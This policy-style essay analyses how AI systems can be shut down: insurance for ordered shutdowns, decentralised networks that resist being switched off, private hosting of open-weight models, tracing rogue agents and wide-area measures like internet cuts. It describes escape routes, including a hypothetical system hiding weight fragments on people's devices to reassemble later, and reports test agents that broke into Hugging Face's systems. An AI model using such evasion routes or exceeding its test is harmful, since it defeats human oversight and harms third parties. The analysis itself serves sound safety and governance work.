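If every chip is rented all year, revenue is $876 million, so the expected loss is about 0.05% of revenue. At $2.50 an hour, the daily loss rises to $3 million and the expected loss to $600,000 a year, but the percentage stays the same.

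The actual financial loss could be smaller. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that starting a 100-megawatt data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. The example needs about half as much power, so its loss would be roughly $700,000 a day. However, an interruption differs from a late start because an operator whose machines were already running still has to pay its staff and lenders.

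An insurer would charge more than the expected loss. At the catastrophe bond rate of 10–14%, cover for the full $24 million would cost $2.4–3.4 million a year, which is still affordable at 0.3–0.4% of revenue.

The 2% is a guess, since one ordered withdrawal is too few to calculate a rate. Insurers have managed with little data before. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI risks, notes that by the 1970s insurers put the rate of serious nuclear incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. That estimate turned out to be roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000.

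### Why the estimate is too low

The calculation treats each shutdown as a separate accident, but one order may stop many sites at once because they run the same model. Suppose 20 operators of this size insure each other. If their shutdowns are independent, they will face more than two claims in fewer than one year in a hundred, so a reserve of $48 million is nearly always enough. If one order stops them all, the claims come to $480 million, close to AI Frontiers' estimate of the most an initial bond fund could hold. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the operators need ten times as much capital if their sites all shut down together.

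CSIS makes the same point about AI failures in general, and compares them to terrorism or a pandemic. Insurers lost $32.5 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and quickly restricted or withdrew terrorism cover, so the American government had to step in. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar guarantee for extreme AI losses. That guarantee would help pay for downtime only if it explicitly included ordered shutdowns.

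The calculation also leaves out customers' losses. A company that pays $1 to rent a chip presumably uses it to earn more than $1. If customers lose $5 for every $1 of lost rent, a ten-day stop costs $144 million altogether, and the expected loss rises to $2.9 million a year. The real ratio could be much higher for a hospital and much lower for a research project that can wait.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. An operator with generous insurance has less reason to check what its customers are running. If weaker checks doubled the chance of a shutdown, the expected loss would double too. A fixed payout can even make a shutdown profitable. If half the chips in the example are unrented, the operator earns $50,000 an hour, but after the first twelve hours of a shutdown the policy pays $80,000.

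Trout argues that insurers can, on balance, reduce risk-taking by inspecting customers, requiring safety measures and charging careless customers more. For shutdown cover, they could require regular tests of the cut-off and limit payouts to the operator's recent revenue.

Trout recommends a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear plants already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It also covers long accidental outages, with weekly payments that start after a waiting period. This is probably the closest insurance precedent, although its outage cover normally requires physical damage too. A mutual could make AI companies monitor each other, but if one order stopped all its members, they would still all claim at once.

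### Customers who need the service

Service credits are discounts that a provider gives customers when it misses a promised level of availability. Tech Jacks Solutions says these promises typically exclude suspensions ordered by a government. Removing that exclusion would help customers but make operators more reluctant to shut down, because the credits would add to the cost of every false alarm.

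Legal protection would prevent customers from suing an operator that stopped a system in good faith, much as American banks are protected when they report suspicious transactions. This would be most useful to a colocation data centre whose customer is running a dangerous agent, because the centre may lose little rent by cutting off one customer but could face a large lawsuit. To keep operators from using the protection to get rid of unwanted customers, the law would need to define good faith narrowly, perhaps by requiring written evidence and a prompt report to the authorities.

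Customers who cannot claim compensation need another way to keep working. The briefing on Mondaq describes an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to register new clients. The firm could manage without the agent for a few days, but a few weeks might be disastrous. The briefing suggests relying on older models where possible, because a government is less likely to order them offline. It also suggests preparing to switch to another provider or to manual work.

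Switching can take a long time. In June 2026, three months after the US government blacklisted Anthropic, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026).

An older model helps only if there is hardware to run it on, so an operator whose whole data centre is shut down needs spare chips elsewhere. If the operator in the example kept 5,000 chips idle for emergencies, it would give up $87.6 million a year in rent, over 180 times its expected loss from shutdowns. It would be much cheaper to rent those chips to customers who accept interruptions and switch hospitals to them during a shutdown.

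Gartner's *First Take* (2026) recommends designing AI systems that can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model on the customer's own servers. This is sensible for the customer, but every private copy kept ready makes AI harder to shut down overall.

### Interruptible electricity

The closest working precedent is the interruptible electricity contract, in which a large user promises to reduce its demand when the grid is short of power. In return it gets a lower price or a yearly payment, and it pays a penalty if it doesn't cut back. Other customers ultimately bear the cost, because the alternative is to build more power plants.

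Bitcoin miners have used such arrangements for years. Riot Platforms, which runs mines in Texas, reported $31.7 million in credits for August 2023, partly from selling back electricity it had bought in advance. It mined 333 bitcoins that month, worth about $9 million, so leaving machines off was at times far more profitable than running them.

AI companies have started to make similar agreements. In August 2025, Google announced contracts with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce or postpone machine-learning work when the grid is under strain. It did not give payment figures. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that July, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while important jobs kept running. A partial cut like this is useful to a grid operator, but it is far from a shutdown.

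Utilities and data centres disagree about whether such flexibility should be voluntary. Particle News reported in 2025 that the grid operator PJM had proposed connecting some new data centres without guaranteeing them power in emergencies. Technology companies objected, and several governors asked for incentives instead.

The payments are small compared with the value of AI computing. PJM's capacity price for the year from June 2026 is about $329 per megawatt per day. At that price, the 50-megawatt data centre in the example could earn at most $6 million a year, which it earns from its chips in two and a half days. A data centre can accept that deal because it expects to be called on for only a few hours, and may be able to run on generators during them.

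But $6 million is also more than twelve times the expected yearly loss from a shutdown order. A government could therefore pay operators a yearly fee for having a tested cut-off, whether or not it used it, and nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether an order had been necessary. An operator that refused an order would have to return the fee, as in the electricity market. However, $6 million would exceed the revenue lost by complying only for shutdowns of up to two and a half days. For longer ones, the government would need to add a fine or compensation.

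### Networks that penalise absence

In many decentralised networks, a participant that goes offline loses money automatically, and the software makes no exception for a government order.

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, divides new digital tokens among participants according to how validators score their work. A participant whose electricity is cut off earns nothing. Each Bittensor subnetwork has a limited number of places, 256 by default. When they are full, a newcomer replaces the participant that has earned the least, unless that participant joined recently. Someone who obeyed a ten-day shutdown order might therefore lose their place and have to pay the entry fee again.

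The rules of Ethereum, a non-AI network that records payments and runs contracts, show how a network can penalise participants for going offline at the same time. Participants called validators deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. A validator that goes offline alone loses slightly less than it would have earned, or less than 0.1% of its deposit over ten days.

If validators holding more than a third of the deposits are offline, the network can no longer finalise transactions. After about 26 minutes, it starts taking increasing amounts from the offline validators' deposits, until the online validators hold two-thirds of the remaining deposits. If half the network went offline for ten days, each offline validator would lose about 14% of its deposit. Under rules like these, participants would have the strongest reason to resist an order that stopped many of them at once.

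A network could instead excuse participants who are ordered to shut down. The participant would submit the order, signed by a court or agency, and the software would freeze its account. The participant would keep its place and deposit but earn nothing. The network would have to agree on which authorities to recognise, and participants in some countries might refuse to trust those in others. Ethereum has a further obstacle, because it takes deposits from absent validators so that it can start finalising transactions again. If it excused them all, it might be unable to do so until they returned.

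A mutual fund among participants could replace some of the lost income. Suppose 1,000 participants each earn $100 a day and pay 1% of it into the fund, which collects $365,000 in a year. If the fund pays 80% of lost earnings for up to ten days, or at most $800 per person, it could cover more than 450 separate claims. If an order stopped everyone at once, the money would run out in under five days. Members would also have to prove their identity, or one person with many accounts could make many claims.

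Bittensor's payments also make a partial shutdown harder. The tokens that absent participants would have earned go to those still working, which raises their earnings and attracts replacements. Compensation might persuade some owners to switch their machines off, but the network would then pay others more to take over the work.

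## Privately hosted copies and networks without an owner

A network can penalise or pay only its participants. Someone who runs a finished model on private hardware has no place in the network to lose and no payment to return, and the authorities may not know that the machine exists. Caps on training don't help much here, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running it at only a few.

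### What one copy needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but most of them belong to 896 sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only 16 experts for each fragment of text. About 104 billion weights are active at a time. At roughly two operations per active weight, one fragment costs

2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. A copy of K3 writing 100 fragments of text a second would take about 1,500 years to use that much compute, and would write nearly five trillion fragments in that time. A limit that stops a developer from training such a model would therefore not stop anyone from running a copy.

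Memory is a bigger obstacle. The next fragment may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all the weights readily accessible. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's at 1.56 terabytes. People often shrink large models by rounding each weight to 4 bits. Runpod, another cloud company, explains that Moonshot had already done this to most of K3 before releasing it. Further compression is therefore more likely to harm the results.

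One server with eight B300 chips can run a single copy, but vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, calls for several machines to serve many customers. Hyperstack runs the model on 32 older H100 chips, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day.

K3 can be run more cheaply if speed doesn't matter much. A forum user on Hugging Face estimates that 16 DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, could run it at home for a little over $100,000. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes running a version of the model compressed to 817 gigabytes on four Apple desktops. Each computer cost about $16,000, according to MindStudio, though Apple reportedly no longer sells that configuration. The cluster produced a working scheduling app about as good as one from a cloud service, but a single app is a limited test.

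Such clusters use little power. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a test by Jeff Geerling in which four Mac Studios ran an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at about 28 tokens a second on less than 500 watts. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* estimates that a server with Nvidia's B200 chips would do 50 times as much work but also use 50 times as much power.

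| Hardware | Model | Cost | Power | Comparable household load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | about $40,000 | under 0.5 kW | a gaming computer |
| 4 Mac Studios with 2 TB of memory | Kimi K3, compressed | about $64,000 | probably similar | a gaming computer |
| 16 DGX Sparks | Kimi K3 | just over $100,000 | up to 2.5 kW | a European kettle |
| 1 server with 8 B300s | Kimi K3 | several hundred thousand dollars | about 14 kW | one or two home car chargers |
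| 4 servers with 32 H100s | Kimi K3 | $64 an hour to rent | about 40 kW | the average use of some 30 American homes |

The Sparks might run all day, which would use 60 kilowatt-hours, about twice as much as an average American home uses in a day. A utility could notice that if it were looking, but a house with electric heating can use as much in winter.

Most people who download K3 still can't run it, according to a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model for a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla apparently didn't count K3 as a single-server model, although it runs on one of the newest servers. The number of people who could host a leading model privately is therefore limited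 for now, but it includes any business or criminal group with $100,000 to spend.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the gap at about 4.4 months.

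Ergo has the same score that Claude Fable 5 had in June, when the American government's directive led Anthropic to withdraw that model for 19 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher, and nobody can withdraw its weights, which became public on November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's release.

The gap may be larger in the abilities that worry governments most. The Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from IT之家, lists scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 20.7, against 30.4 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 42.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

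The gap was only 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, but Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, a lab had this level of ability more than two months before anyone could download a model that capable. A government could use that time to prepare if the lab told it what the private model could do.

### Proving that every copy is gone

Barnett works at MIRI, which also drafted Scher and colleagues' treaty, and asks how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. The central argument concerns verifiable deletion, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Training a large model puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more during the run. Someone may have taken a copy before inspectors arrived, and the developer's own staff could have done so most easily. Even a government that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to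 a rival.

Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett therefore wants restraint to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Otherwise governments would have to watch how people run models, even on clusters far too small to matter for training.

*The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways to lose control and rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms, which Barnett says cuts the compute for a given ability between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the estimate;
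- new types of AI, or ways of getting much more out of a model by running it for longer;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of its weights;
- the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

The last of these is the most speculative. Evaluations suggest that current models can perform many of the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines, but provide less evidence about whether a model could keep running for long while people tried to stop it.

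The point about deletion seems right to me, and Kimi K3 shows how little hardware a surviving copy needs. But the point matters less when the danger depends on scale. A developer that wanted to automate AI research might need many thousands of copies working at once, which would have to run at sites large enough to find. Barnett grants something similar for models that are dangerous only when they use a lot of computing per answer.

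Hacking needs much less computing power. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If one eight-chip server can run 50 agents, which is only a guess, 700 agents would need 14 servers, or 112 chips, which would fit in a shipping container.

Barnett also treats the danger of a released model as permanent, but some of that danger fades. A model that can break into many websites today will be less useful to attackers once people have fixed the flaws it exploits, and defenders will have had better closed models for some months before an open one matches them. This doesn't help with a model that can design a biological weapon, since people can't strengthen their immune systems nearly as quickly as they can fix software.

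It is also unclear when to act, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that somebody could modify to help build a harmful successor. Read broadly, this may cover models that people have already downloaded, although Barnett assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running.

That uncertainty supports cheap precautions more clearly than it supports an immediate halt, and *The Closing Window* mostly recommends such precautions. Governments would track AI chips and encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying hardware. This could limit the number of private AI servers. It would do little about Mac Studios, which a register of AI chips would probably not list, even though four of them can hold more weights than the treaty's 1,280-gigabyte limit allows. It would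 also come too late for the older chips without controls that people already own.

### How a network survives losing machines

Owners who lack the hardware to hold a whole model can each hold a slice. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a prototype that trains and runs models this way. It divides a model into blocks, each with its own training goal, so a machine can train one block without holding the others. Training proceeds in rounds, much as in DiLoCo, but a coordinator averages only the updates that arrive before a deadline. An update's arrival time is the sum of its computing time, the network delay and its transfer time (size ÷ bandwidth). If no updates for a block arrive in time, the coordinator keeps the old version.

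A machine that has lost power looks the same to the coordinator as a slow one, so the round simply finishes without it.

Toth and Oprisa simulated this on a single chip. The model's prediction error barely rose, from 1.910 to 1.913, when 86% of updates arrived on time instead of all of them. At 61% the error was 2.160, and most results below that were worse. Waiting for 86% of the updates over a slow network took nearly five times as long as a run on a fast one. The model was tiny and the network was simulated, but the result fits the much larger tests by Avraham and colleagues, in which training began to get worse below about 85% participation.

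When running a finished model, however, a network can't wait until the next round for a missing slice, because the text has to pass through every slice in order. If no machine online holds one of the slices, the model produces nothing, so networks store each slice on several machines.

Suppose a network splits Kimi K3 into 10 slices of 156 gigabytes, with K machines holding each one. If the authorities switch off a share q of the machines at random, the chance that at least one holder of every slice remains is

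(1 − q^K)¹⁰.

| Share of machines switched off | 5 holders per slice | 10 holders per slice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 80% | 2% | 32% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1% |

Cutting off half the machines at random would probably not stop the model, but targeting specific machines is much more effective. If the model is split into ten slices and five machines hold each one, switching off the five that hold slice seven leaves the other 45 unable to run the model. For an open-weight model, though, the interruption is short, because anyone can download slice seven again and join the network.

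These networks generate text slowly. If each token (a fragment of text) passes through ten machines and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the network produces at most two tokens a second for one user. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) reports that Petals, a network in which volunteers jointly run large models, has reached up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

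BlockTrain avoids most of the delay by refining a whole passage in one pass through the machines. Toth and Oprisa served a model of 75.8 billion weights this way from three computers connected over the internet. This tested speed, not the quality of a model that size. The method works only for models trained for it, so it would not speed up K3.

### What is still central

Long lists five properties that large-scale decentralised training needs, and in 2024 no system had all five. The training must work over ordinary internet connections, split models too large for one machine, let machines join and leave freely, accept machines of different speeds, and keep working when some participants are hostile. The last property rules out a master server, since one hostile or broken master could ruin the whole training run.

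The more recent projects still have central components. BlockTrain has its coordinator, the Agora run had its Authorizer, and Covenant-72B had a validator and a commercial storage service. Ordering their operators to shut these down would probably halt training within hours, unless someone had prepared a substitute.

Software is another point of centralisation, because participants need compatible programs and most install whatever the main developers publish. A government could order those developers to release an update that stops the network. Machine owners could refuse to install it, but the update would still split the network into machines that accept it and machines that don't, and each part would be weaker.

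Private hosts also depend on only a few suppliers. Runpod's guide gives only one way to install K3, a ready-made package from vLLM that needs a recent Nvidia driver. An order to vLLM would make the next model harder to host, but it wouldn't affect K3, because software that already works doesn't need updates.

Networks that pay their participants in digital tokens need a way to convert the tokens into ordinary money, and the exchanges that do this are companies with addresses and licences. If the exchanges stopped trading a network's token, participants with large electricity bills would soon leave, but hobbyists and anyone with a strong reason of their own to keep the model running would stay.

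The machines may be less scattered than their owners. Each Covenant-72B participant had at least eight high-end chips, and machines with that many chips are usually in data centres. If many participants rent from the same few cloud companies, an order to those companies could remove a large part of the network at once. A network of home computers would not have this weakness, but it would be much slower.

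These central points are more useful against training than against running a finished model, and none of them would stop a person with four Mac Studios and a saved copy of the weights from running the model.

### The No-Off Problem

Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a company developing decentralised training, calls the inability to halt such a network the "No-Off Problem". The owner of a data centre can switch it off, but a decentralised model keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold it, so stopping it would require its participants to withdraw nearly all at once.

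In Long's Protocol Learning design, participants own a share of the model in proportion to the computing power they contribute. As the model improves, they would lose more by leaving, and newcomers would gain more by joining. Long also considers the possibility that a model could be persuasive enough to recruit people and their machines itself.

Long expects these networks to grow very large if they pay. Volunteers for the Folding@home project, which simulates proteins, reached 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020, less than a hundredth of the computing power Meta planned to own in 2024. Bitcoin miners, who earn money, used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, around 70 times the power of Meta's planned chips. But data centres have grown, and 17 gigawatts is now only about 14 times what Colossus 2 draws. Bitcoin mining hardware also can't train AI models, so a network would have to attract owners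 of AI chips, who already have paying customers.

Long suggests sabotage as one emergency brake. If a network checks only a sample of contributions and destroys the deposit of anyone caught cheating, a government could keep joining and sending false results. If the network checks 5% of updates and each deposit is $1,000, a false update costs $50 on average. Ten thousand of them would cost $500,000, which is cheap for a government facing a dangerous model.

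However, Long's list of requirements includes resistance to hostile participants, which would also help a network resist a government's sabotage. Long cites a method that provably works with up to 9% of participants being hostile, though it doesn't yet work for models split into slices. Sabotage also affects only training. Once a model is finished, a saboteur could at most hold a slice and return nonsense until the network noticed and used another machine.

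### Would decentralisation lower the risk anyway?

Long regards the No-Off Problem as the most serious long-term danger of Protocol Learning but still concludes that such networks would make AI safer overall, partly because they would spread power. If a few companies own the models that teach children, for example, those companies also influence what the children believe. Shared ownership would give small countries and ordinary people a say. Long also thinks it would ease competition between companies, because cooperating would produce better models than competing.

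This depends on who contributes the compute. Long concedes that participants with more compute would have more influence, and large companies can join too. A company with a million chips could outvote thousands of hobbyists. It is also unclear why a successful network would end the race instead of joining it as another competitor.

Long also argues that everyone could inspect a decentralised model's training data and methods, which would remove the risk of hidden faults that a company had introduced or missed. This openness would help outside researchers, but they couldn't learn from a list of the training data how the finished model will behave. The network would also have to accept contributions from strangers, who might introduce faults of their own.

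Long argues that in Protocol Learning, no group of participants could assemble a full set of weights without using more compute than retraining the model would take. Nobody could then remove the safeguards privately, because any change would have to be approved through the network.

If this worked, it would also make the model easier to get rid of, because the network would hold the only copy. Switching off every machine that holds a given slice and erasing their disks would destroy the model permanently, which is impossible with Kimi K3. The model's owners would presumably store many copies of each slice to prevent that. The guarantee is still a goal, and in 2024 Long left the technical details to later work.

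Others defend decentralisation without relying on Long's design. Toth and Oprisa argue that whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is partly advocacy, gives examples of people using models they hold themselves. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa use phones without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

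The withdrawal of Fable 5 also supports this view. Customers who rented the model lost it because of an order aimed at somebody else, whereas a company with its own model could have kept working. Private copies protect people from a government or supplier that abuses its control, because neither can take the model away. It is hard to see how anyone could keep that protection and also guarantee that every dangerous copy can be stopped.

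In practice, the conflict mainly concerns K3.1 Pro and its successors, which are useful to independent businesses for the same reasons they are useful to attackers. The cassava model fits on a phone and doesn't need a shutdown plan. Most of Mozilla's case would still hold under a rule that covered only the few most capable models.

### Finding the machine

Cutting the power to an AI system requires knowing where its hardware is. Investigators usually start with the damage and have to trace it back towards its source, but they can stop an attack without tracing it very far.

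According to OpenAI, AI agents it was testing compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could tell AI agents were responsible but said it did not know which model was behind them.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day. That was four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the intrusion had ended. During that week, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the building to disconnect.

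The agents had used other people's login details and had sent some requests through other companies' web services. A victim who receives such a request sees the intermediary's address. To trace the request further, investigators need the intermediary's records, then those of the company before it, and each company may be in a different country.

Investigators may also have to find two machines. An agent is an ordinary program that sends requests to a model, and the program can run on a laptop while the model runs in a distant data centre. Disconnecting either machine stops the agent temporarily, but if investigators find only the laptop, its owner can restart the program elsewhere.

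Even the owner of the machines can know where agents are running and fail to recognise the danger. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff traced odd network activity to the same kind of test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.

The July case was fairly easy because the agents ran at a large company that kept logs, investigated and came forward. Someone running a private copy for criminal purposes would do none of this.

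A peer-to-peer network is easier to trace than a private copy in one respect, because its machines have to find each other and an investigator who joins can usually collect the addresses of at least some of them. Participants can hide behind relays, which slows their connections, and an address in an uncooperative country may be of little use. A private copy that serves only its owner has no peers to reveal it, so investigators may have to rely on the hardware seller or someone who knows the owner.

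## Cutting power or networks over a wide area

If investigators cannot trace a dangerous AI system to particular machines, a government could cut power or internet access across a whole region in the hope that the machines are there. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list three last resorts: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and releasing cyberweapons that reach large numbers of computers. They consider it relatively straightforward to stop a system that runs only in data centres, but don't know whether anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest these measures only as subjects for research.

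*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, examines three measures: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. The study assumes that the system has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only what the United States could do quickly and alone, so it leaves out power cuts at individual data centres. However, Vermeer notes that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better when officials know their target.

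### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which can destroy small electronic components. Longer wires pick up more.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so the same piece of metal would pick up only 50 volts inside. Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded because of how companies build them. Power lines are long and stand in the open, so the pulse might damage the grid and leave many chips intact. The data centres would then switch to their generators.

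A pulse also covers less ground than one might expect. One explosion can affect over a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain size. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need

0.1 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 warheads.

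The explosions could not all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere has to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold. The pulse must disable enough hardware, which nobody can check without setting one off. The United States must have enough suitable warheads and missiles. The attack must hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers must not mistake it for the start of a war, even though American nuclear weapons would be exploding above their territory. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for a global attack.

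### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop a system from copying itself and coordinating its copies, though existing copies would keep running. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

One option is to remove the routes between networks. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest ones, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.

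Disabling the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, may be easier. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many computers keep a local copy of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Software that stores numerical addresses doesn't need the directory, so this measure might disrupt far more people than AI systems.

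The third way is to unplug the equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Unplugging all the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even then satellites and private cables would still work. But traffic is concentrated at a few places, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic.

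Even a partial network shutdown could slow the spread of a large model. Sending Kimi K3's weights at 10 megabits per second, for example, would take two weeks. The shutdown would do much less to stop running copies from coordinating, because a short instruction needs hardly any bandwidth. People would also have to find and remove those copies without using the internet.

### Programs that fight the system

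Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" program would look for copies of the system and delete them.

Both would have to break into other people's computers and keep running there. The vermin would also have to change themselves faster than the rogue system could learn to remove them. An off-switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use it first.

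A hunter/killer program must be strong enough to defeat the rogue system and still remain under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it can do both. It would have a large advantage in computing power, though, because the government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal capacity a little at a time.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is the most likely of the three measures to work, but calls it highly speculative. It would also put a second self-copying program on the world's computers, which officials would have to shut down too if it went wrong.

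Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and told Vox that people propose "wild options" as if they were viable. The study is preliminary and considers only what one country can do alone, which excludes the measures that look most practical. Vermeer recognises this and recommends that governments agree on local and national responses before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of RAND exercises in which people played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants also thought that current capabilities were inadequate and stressed the need to build resilience in advance.

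### Deciding how far to go

A government with these options would still need a rule for when to use them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause.

| Class | What the authorities disrupt | Examples against a hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most one data centre | closer monitoring, isolating particular machines |
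| 1 | important infrastructure, selectively | shutting down cloud regions, splitting or closing networks, disabling robots |
| 2 | essential infrastructure across wide areas | shutting down power and factories |

Against a hostile system, officials would move up one class at a time and keep each measure in place until they were sure it had worked. In an accident where many AI agents set each other off in a chain reaction, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, an automatic circuit breaker can instead separate the agents and restart them soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

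An AI system that escapes is easiest to stop early, while it still depends on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher expects the difficulty to rise sharply after that, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many more than two or three.

Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. This rule is sensible, but it should also account for the chance that the measures fail. Suppose a regional blackout costs $2 billion a day, lasts ten days and has a one-in-four chance of stopping the system. The blackout would cost $20 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the system would otherwise cause more than $80 billion in damage. The case for a blackout is weaker still if nobody can locate the system, because officials cannot be confident that it is inside the affected area.

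The blackout has to last until people have removed the system, which could otherwise start running again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces when the restrictions end. Kimi K3's weights would fit on 1,560 devices in pieces of one gigabyte each.

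Gruetzemacher suggests that hunter/killer programs might be most useful at this stage because they don't cut off a system's power or connections quickly enough to contain it. The surest remedy is to leave the networks off until people have replaced the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do that unless the damage already threatened humanity's survival.

### China's action against Bitcoin miners

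Nobody has tried a wide-area cut against an AI system, but China has used its electricity suppliers against Bitcoin mining, which is also dispersed computing. Mining machines compete to solve a puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The network's computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses it makes per second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

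The crackdown on virtual currency mining began province by province in 2021. In May, Inner Mongolia announced that it would supervise data centres, cloud companies, private power plants and internet cafes, according to China Services Info's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*. Qinghai closed all its mining projects on June 9.

Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, followed on June 18. It gave the state-owned utility, State Grid, two days to close 26 companies, Ye and Feng reported in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners at once and report back within a week. The notice told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).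 Mines in Sichuan lost power early on June 20.

According to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*, the 26 companies had registered with the government, and most had permission to operate in special industrial zones. This made them easy to find. Many other mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, so State Grid could not easily see them.

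Cambridge University's data show that China's ban on bitcoin mining had a large immediate effect. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network's computing power fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban. But China's share had already been falling sharply, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), so some of the industry was probably leaving anyway.

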